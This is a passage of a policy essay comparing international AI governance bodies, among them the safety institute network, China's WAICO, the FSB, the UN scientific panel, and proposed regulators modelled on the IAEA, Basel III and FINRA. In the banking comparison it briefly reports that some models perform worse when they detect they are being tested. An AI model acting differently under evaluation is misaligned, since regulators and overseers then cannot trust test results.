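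The network of AI safety institutes is closer in form to the Basel Committee, since government agencies cooperate in it without a treaty. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. Members have jointly tested models in several languages to see whether their methods give comparable results. Making methods comparable is mostly a coordination problem, because every institute gains from methods that others can repeat, and no country loses a market by sharing a test.

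The network's original purpose has changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its agency the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". They kept working together, so the change may have little effect on their technical work. But it fits Roger's view that the preferences of a few strong national agencies shape the common work of networks of regulators. As of July 2026 the UN panel still listed the network among the active forums, though under its old name.

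### China's organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 members as 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India, Japan or any European Union country. Kenya belongs to WAICO and was also a founding member of the safety institutes' network.

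The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization barely exists yet. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement establishing it. According to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so it was apparently not in force then. In the summer, members had not settled who would lead the organisation.

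On paper, WAICO pools more authority than the Basel Committee or the FSB. Its council of member governments must try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so with 38 members, 26 could meet and 18 of those could decide. Magliveras describes no veto for China, and worries more about the early days, when an organisation with three members could hold a meeting of two.

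The voting rule may matter less than what members want from China. WAICO's functions include training, joint research, encouraging open-source AI and matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it. China will be by far the largest supplier, and the headquarters is in Shanghai. A government that hopes to get Chinese technology has little reason to outvote China, just as exporters had little reason to outvote the United States over shipping emissions.

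WAICO's funding rules are unusually open. Members will pay annual contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's classes and possibly on their ability to pay. The council can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, if the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Until WAICO publishes a budget, outsiders cannot tell whether these rules will spread the cost widely or leave China to pay most of it.

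The state news agency Xinhua described the new organisation, WAICO, as a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all" in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eurasia Group used similar language about finance, but neither the United States nor its main allies joined WAICO. Much of what WAICO plans to offer is closer to a club good, since it can reserve training and joint projects for members. These benefits are a good way to recruit members and may be useful to countries with little AI capacity of their own.

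The agreement also lets WAICO align rules and technical standards on AI, which could bring it into conflict with other bodies. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, asks whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards. Those standards could spread without any pressure, because most members have limited technical capacity and might adopt whatever standards come with the technology.

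### The Financial Stability Board's AI work

The FSB could take up AI without a new treaty or a General Assembly vote, because it already monitors weaknesses in the financial system, and banks' use of AI is a possible one. In a November 2024 report, it warned that many financial firms could come to depend on the same few suppliers, that similar models could lead them to trade in the same direction, and that AI could make cyberattacks and fraud easier.

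In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a consultation on AI, which sets no standard. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 about frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Within a few years, this established body has moved from studying how banks use AI to raising frontier models with ministers.

Chinese and American officials both sit on the FSB, while none of the newer arrangements has kept both countries involved for long. This is the best recent evidence for Eurasia Group's view that financial institutions can keep rivals working together. The United States has objected to the UN taking up AI but has stayed in the FSB as it does the same, probably because central bankers and finance officials control the FSB's work and can block anything they dislike.

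The FSB's influence is limited to finance, however. Its members can tell a bank to test a model before using it or to have a second supplier ready, but they generally have no authority over the company that trains the model and cannot stop its release. Even within finance, the FSB's policies are not legally binding. Its AI work has therefore not yet required a government or a leading AI company to give anything up, which may be why it has gone smoothly.

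### What governments want from these bodies

In February 2026 the American representative called the UN panel and the meetings where it reports a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". That autumn, American diplomats also tried to keep the ITU out of AI governance and ethics.

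This reasoning is almost the reverse of Eurasia Group's. The American government agrees that AI is extremely important, but sees that as a reason to keep control at home. The rival-standards game also predicts this choice for a country with a strong outside option. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. With such a large lead, the United States has little to gain from rules that other countries help to write.

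The United States takes part in some international work on AI. It belongs to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, and an American institute runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC committee on AI. These bodies compare methods, write voluntary standards or deal with a single industry. The United States seems to accept technical cooperation in bodies where it has experts and can block what it dislikes, but to oppose general discussion of AI in bodies where each country has one vote.

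China wants more of that general discussion. At the General Assembly in February, its representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In November its foreign ministry described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation with developing countries and invited more of them to join. China gives up little by taking this position, because sharing technology wins it partners and customers, and neither the panel nor WAICO can demand to inspect a Chinese model.

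European governments have stressed the UN panel's independence the most. In February the representative of Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and more than a dozen other countries, called that independence "essential to its legitimacy". Germany and Spain are two of the panel's four donors. Magliveras expects the European Union never to join WAICO because it already has its own AI law. Europe has many researchers and a large market but few of the leading AI companies, so a respected panel of independent scientists is probably one of its better ways to influence AI.

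Each of the three powers can thus choose the arrangement in which it is strongest and present it as good for everyone. Guterres has tried to keep the efforts connected. He attended the signing in Shanghai and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

### Tests still to come

The UN panel's members have been in office for less than ten months, and WAICO has not yet had to make a contested decision. None of the five bodies has written a rule that would force an AI company to change or delay a product. They have not faced anything like the pressure that governments put on accounting standards in 2008 or on shipping emissions in 2025, so we cannot tell from their record whether they would withstand it.

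Governments have agreed fairly easily to set up international bodies that study AI, compare tests and train officials, but they have not seriously tried to create an inspector or a regulator. Fearon's selection effect would produce this same pattern, so the smooth start of the existing bodies is a poor guide to how a regulator would fare.

The approval rule has already made a visible difference. The United States opposed the UN panel and did not back the second safety report, but both expert groups published on schedule because they did not need any government's approval. At the FSB, where members decide by consensus, both great powers take part and the output is cautious. With so few cases, other differences between the bodies could explain this, including how little any of them can demand. Still, the pattern fits the climate panel, where government approval brought wider acceptance but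 slowed the work.

The panel will face harder tests of its independence in 2027 and 2029. It will present its first full report in New York in May 2027, after governments and companies have had a year to learn how its members work. All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, so the General Assembly will have to fill every seat at once. By then, governments will know which experts they would prefer not to reappoint.

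## Proposals for an insulated AI regulator, tested against the evidence

Researchers, consultants and AI executives have proposed bodies that could make a company change or delay a product, and others that would only advise governments or collect warnings. Most proposals borrow from an existing institution, so that institution's record is some evidence of how the new body would perform.

| Proposed body | Members | Main power | Money | Intended insulation |
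|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board (2023) | Officials and regulators, as at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), in direct contact with technology companies | Remove dangerous models, or tell national authorities to | Not specified | Technical expertise, with governments' backing |
| International AI Organization (2023) | States, with experts and civil society groups on the board | Certify countries, whose trade then depends on the certificate | No source named in the summary | A balanced board, and penalties that members must apply |
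| Agency modelled on nuclear inspection (2024) | States | Monitor safeguards and inspect data centres | Governments, if it follows the nuclear agency | Chip supplies that depend on compliance |
| US-led forum (2026) | Governments, perhaps including China, and independent experts | Set standards and offer technology to those who follow them | No source reported | Independent experts, and access to American technology |
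| US standards body (2026) | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Test models before release | Mostly industry | Private status under federal oversight |
| UN panel with a council of states (2025) | 15 to 20 experts and 40 states | Publish reports | The council advises on the budget | A two-thirds vote to change the experts' text |
| Warning system based on Basel III (2026) | National agencies | Collect incident reports and tighten controls as risk grows | Governments, by implication | Legal limits on the use of data, courts and an oversight board |

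### A stability board that could remove models

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman propose a technocratic Geotechnology Stability Board that would pool expertise and respond to AI crises. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) argues that the board is needed because AI is almost certain to spread to people who might use it as a weapon. The board would also oversee open-source AI models, which anyone can download. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

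The FSB has no comparable power, which is probably one reason governments don't interfere with it. A company ordered to remove a model could lose its main product, so its government would have a strong reason to resist.

The order would also have to come quickly, before people made copies. A board that needed consensus could not act if one member objected. Staff could act alone instead, but Hooghe and colleagues found only two secretariats in their dataset that took final decisions of any kind. Bremmer and Suleyman also want states to keep a final veto over policy. The board could reconcile speed with that veto if governments agreed in advance on what makes a model too dangerous and left the staff to apply the criteria. This would follow Gehring's account of how procedures create independence, but governments would then fight over the criteria.

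### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would judge how well countries regulate AI. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country's own regulator applies the standards to companies there.
3. The organisation checks the country's regulation and certifies it if it meets the standards.
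4. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and may also stop selling them advanced chips.

A country could lose its own certificate if it failed to enforce the bans. Governments normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this rule they would have to act together to avoid punishing one. A large enough trade penalty would also remove the temptation to break the rules.

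Such a penalty works best against countries that need the market. The United States used the same kind of pressure to stop the emissions plan at the International Maritime Organization, one of the three bodies Trager and colleagues based their design on. Few governments could afford to ban every product that American AI had helped to make, so the scheme would probably need the United States from the start. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin alone, which would also give its members a fallback if wider talks failed. The group might use the penalty to bring in medium-sized economies, but it would have much less effect on Washington or Beijing.

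National regulators, not foreign inspectors, would deal with the AI companies. This should ease governments' fear of losing industrial secrets, but the scheme would then depend on each regulator's honesty. Jones found that some banking regulators adopt Basel standards on paper and enforce them laxly, and AI regulators would face the same temptation.

Trager and colleagues would give board seats to states with and without advanced AI, partly to keep members from using the organisation for unrelated political ends. The Financial Action Task Force, another body they use as a model, suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. A balanced board might make such a decision harder, but no allocation of seats can rule it out.

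### Borrowing from nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that the IAEA is often used as a model for international AI institutions.

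*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building such a regulator in stages. National safety institutes would first evaluate advanced models together and develop their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards and let an International AI Agency monitor compliance. Inspections of data centres would come last. A separate agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

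Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies control most of the technology, and governments do not agree on the danger. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some researchers reply that inspectors could track chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. But chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and running a trained model can take far fewer chips than training it did.

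The IAEA can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI regulator that copied the IAEA exactly would therefore be weakest against the two countries with the most advanced AI, though it might still be quite independent of other countries.

In 1946, before the IAEA existed, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. By that reasoning, the leading powers must expect to gain from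 restraint on AI as well as share a fear of it, and a country that thinks it is winning may not expect to gain.

### American proposals in 2026

In May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a US-led global AI body with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking CAISI, the American testing centre, with safety institutes in other countries. White House officials had already indicated they would reject global governance of AI.

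In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum of government representatives, independent experts and others. Under his plan, AI technology would be available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This access would be a club good, supplied mainly by American companies. Countries without leading AI companies would have a good reason to join, but China has its own models and would gain less. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the global framework as "grounded in a democratic vision for AI" and does not mention China. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that Beijing would regard a body on these terms as a way to lock in an American lead.

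Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the most detailed of the executives' plans, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal regulator. Companies could at first choose to submit their most capable models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary. Hassabis hopes it would lead to shared international standards.

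Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. The body would affect other countries because the American market is so large, as Washington's threat to their banks did in 1987. It could be independent of all foreign governments but still answer to the American government.

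Industry funding creates another problem. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. At FINRA, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it, but critics still worry that the outsiders' interests shift over time. Nguyen and colleagues also expect allied governments to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

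Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a similar regulator that month. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

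In September the White House and AI companies reached a voluntary agreement that relies on the companies to police themselves and carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that hires its own auditor has the same conflict of interest as a bank that pays for its own credit rating.

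### Two-thirds to change the experts' text

A scientific panel needs less power than a regulator, but governments may still want to change what it writes. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the UN settled the rules of its AI panel, proposes a panel with a committee of 15 to 20 experts and a council of 40 states. The experts' annual report would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to amend it. A state that disagreed could add a footnote.

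If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so any 14 states could block a change to a sentence. The proposal by Morse and colleagues therefore makes the experts' text harder to change than it is at the climate panel, where keeping the text requires consensus. They think consensus would take too long for a yearly report on a fast-moving subject.

The design has a weakness. The council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the whole report, so fourteen states without the votes to amend a passage could withhold approval until the experts softened it. The council would also approve the list of experts, who would serve renewable two-year terms, and a scientist who hoped to stay might avoid offending the council.

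Morse and colleagues would exclude current employees and paid consultants of governments or companies from the expert committee. The UN's actual panel has no such ban and no council of states to amend its text, so it has more protection from governments than this design and less from industry. Lall's own research found only a weak link between an organisation's independence on paper and its independence in practice, which is a reason for caution about either set of rules. The two-thirds rule would protect a finding about American or Chinese companies only if 14 states were willing to vote against the United States or China.

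### Basel III rules rewritten for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) takes the comparison with banking further than Eurasia Group did. It adapts six parts of post-crisis bank regulation to AI. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell.

| Basel III | Mehta's version for AI | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and audits for riskier models | No full equivalent |
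| Stricter rules for banks whose failure threatens the system | Stricter rules for the most important AI companies | A similar category in the EU's AI Act |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities rise quickly | Nothing |
| Public disclosure | Reports on computing power, tests and incidents | Some EU duties and voluntary reports |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Partial: Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments to pause in 2026 |
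| Technical staff at central banks | Technical staff at AI regulators | Teams in Britain, the United States and the EU |

Mehta scores a model's potential to do damage as

*C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the computing power used to train it, *A* is how freely it can act and *R* is how many people and systems it reaches. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. A model with *C* = 100, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5 scores 40. If the company isolates the model so that *R* falls to 0.05, the score drops to 4. Mehta would set a minimum for *R* in very capable models, because a company can connect an isolated model to the outside world quickly.

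A second measure counts hours of safety testing, weighted by the testers' independence and their access to the model. Independence adds little if the company decides what the testers can see. In Mehta's illustrative figures, full access has a weight of 1 and use of the public interface alone has a weight of 0.2, so a thousand hours by fully independent outsiders using only the public interface would count as 200. A thousand hours by a company's own testers with full access would count as 300 if their independence weight were 0.3.

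Companies would have a strong incentive to manipulate these scores, as banks did with their risk models. To counter this, Mehta proposes an equivalent of Basel's output floor, with standard tables for scoring models. Like Basel's floor, it would depend on countries adopting it.

As in Basel, each country would run its own part of the system under common standards. Mehta suggests that two units of the US Commerce Department share the American role, but neither has the legal power to demand incident reports. Mehta also warns that a government might use the system to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour, and proposes safeguards including limits on data collection, court review, and an expiry date unless the legislature renews the system. An expiry date would check abuse, but it would also give politicians a regular chance to close or redirect an agency they disliked.

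### How AI compares with banking

Bank supervisors could usually name the harm they wanted to prevent and measure how far a bank's capital fell short, but the harms from AI are harder to define and measure. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These incidents range from privacy breaches to failures of digital security, so governments can agree that incidents are rising without agreeing on what to prevent. Cyberattacks may be becoming an exception. Axios reports that fear of them twice forced the Trump administration to improvise regulation in the summer of 2026.

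The same skills have military value, while bank capital has almost none. Bremmer and Suleyman observe that a system able to drive a car can drive a tank. Trager and colleagues deal with this by leaving military AI out of their scheme, but military and civilian AI are difficult to separate when a civilian model can find weaknesses in an enemy's software. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body testing such models would produce security secrets and become a target for spies.

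An AI regulator would have the advantage of overseeing few companies. Belfield estimates that regulators of the most advanced models could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that only one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain. By comparison, each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A small group is easier to monitor and assemble, but it has too few members to outvote a large one. Belfield also acknowledges that the number would grow if companies learned to train advanced models with less computing power.

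The Basel Committee began as a group of central banks that already had technical staff and authority at home. OpenAI lists some equivalents for AI, including American and British testing institutes and new laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the American institute is part of the Commerce Department, and the president can change its priorities, as the removal of "safety" from its name showed. A network of such agencies would be closer to ministers than central bankers were in 1975, although the early Basel Committee functioned even though not all its members were legally independent.

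Banks are also easier to check than AI. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, so an auditor can look for gaps. Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent equation, and that some models perform worse when they detect that they are being tested. Belfield expects the biggest training runs of 2030 to need five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size, but they would still need to know what its chips were doing.

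The speed of AI development may both hinder and help an international regulator. The United States has still not applied bank rules that regulators agreed on in 2017, while Mehta measures advances in AI in weeks or quarters. A regulator that had to consult every government about each change would always be late. But if Fearon is right that governments bargain harder over rules that will last longer, they may fight less over a test that expires after three months than over a capital standard.

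Banking was easier to regulate than AI in terms of the clarity of the harm, military value, national regulators and verification. AI is easier in terms of the number of companies, and possibly speed. How to weigh these points is a judgement, but military value probably matters most, because it gives governments a reason to resist even a competent and fair regulator.

### Whether AI is too strategic to insulate

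Those who think so can point to governments' own conduct, including the American objections to the UN panel. The Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference calls for a framework centred on the UN, but it also attacks export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". Trager and Belfield both rely on chip export controls to make countries comply. The enforcement method that Western researchers consider most practical is therefore one China already sees as hostile.

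Contact between experts has not removed this disagreement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, helped write the proposal by Trager and colleagues and co-led the World Internet Conference's report with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Even with such ties between experts, governments would still have to agree on chip controls.

The opposing argument is that governments can protect narrow tasks without first settling who leads in AI. Russia, China and the United States kept assigning satellite frequencies together during their disputes over the internet. In May 2026 American officials said they would explore a new channel for regular talks with China about AI, while the White House resisted global rules. Hatz's review includes research on nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals, which was harder for complex technology because each side needed more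 trust before it would share sensitive information. In Lall's research, complexity protected organisations by keeping governments out of the details. Between military rivals it can have the opposite effect, because neither side knows what a technical exchange might reveal.

Narrow tasks may also be safe only because little depends on them. This is a fair reason not to treat them as a substitute for regulation, but a shared test can be useful even if no one has the power to act on a bad result.

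### Dividing a mandate into tasks

The table below divides up the mandate of a hypothetical body with most of the powers in these proposals. It rates each part by how much governments have at stake and how well a leading AI power could manage without the body. "E" marks a rating that governments' conduct directly supports, and "J" marks a judgement. Every entry in the last column is a judgement.

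| Task | Government stakes | How well a leading power could manage alone | Prospects for insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a form for incident reports | Low (J) | Fairly well (J) | Good |
| Develop shared test methods | Low (E) | Fairly well (J) | Good |
| Exchange details of serious incidents | Medium (J) | Badly (J) | Fair |
| Test unreleased models | High (J) | Well (E) | Poor |
| Track chips and inspect data centres | High (E) | Partly (J) | Poor |
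| Order the removal of a dangerous model | High (J) | Badly (J) | Poor |
| Limit releases or slow development | High (E) | Well, while it leads (J) | Very poor |

The low rating for test methods is based on the safety institutes' joint exercises, which continued after the United States and Britain changed their institutes' names and priorities. American and British institutes already test models before release, so neither government needs an international body for that. Export controls are good evidence that chips matter a great deal to Washington, and its opposition to worldwide governance suggests that it would also oppose limits on model releases.

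Poor alternatives to joining a body do not by themselves insulate it from national politics. No country acting alone can remove every copy of a dangerous model, so governments might well join a body that could. They would then compete to control it, because it could order a rival's product destroyed or spare their own.

Incident reporting requires governments to agree on a form, which is a matching game, and then to fill it in honestly. Filling it in is a cheating game, because a government may prefer to read other countries' reports while keeping its own companies' failures quiet.

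Suppose each of two governments gains 3 from the other's reports and loses 2 by filing its own, since a rival might exploit the flaws it discloses. If both report, each gets 1. A government that only reads gets 3, and if neither reports, both get 0. The lowest weight on future payoffs that sustains reporting is (3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or 0.67. If the reports left out details that help an attacker, the loss might fall to 1 and the threshold to 0.33. If the omissions also reduced the value of each report to 2, the threshold would be 0.5. A form that requires less detail can therefore produce more cooperation, as long as the reports remain useful. Mehta's reporting form leaves out model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details for similar reasons.

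Funding rules can also differ by task. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for any of the work of defining "safe". Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the tests, under agreements that tie companies' funding to guaranteed access. This would protect the most sensitive decisions from industry, but someone else would have to pay for them, and governments that paid could expect influence in return.

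A body that began with forms and test methods might later receive stronger powers. Hassabis proposes making tests voluntary at first and compulsory later, and Belfield proposes introducing inspections last. The Basel Committee is a partial precedent. It began with the supervision of foreign branches and agreed on a capital standard 13 years later, but only under American and British pressure.
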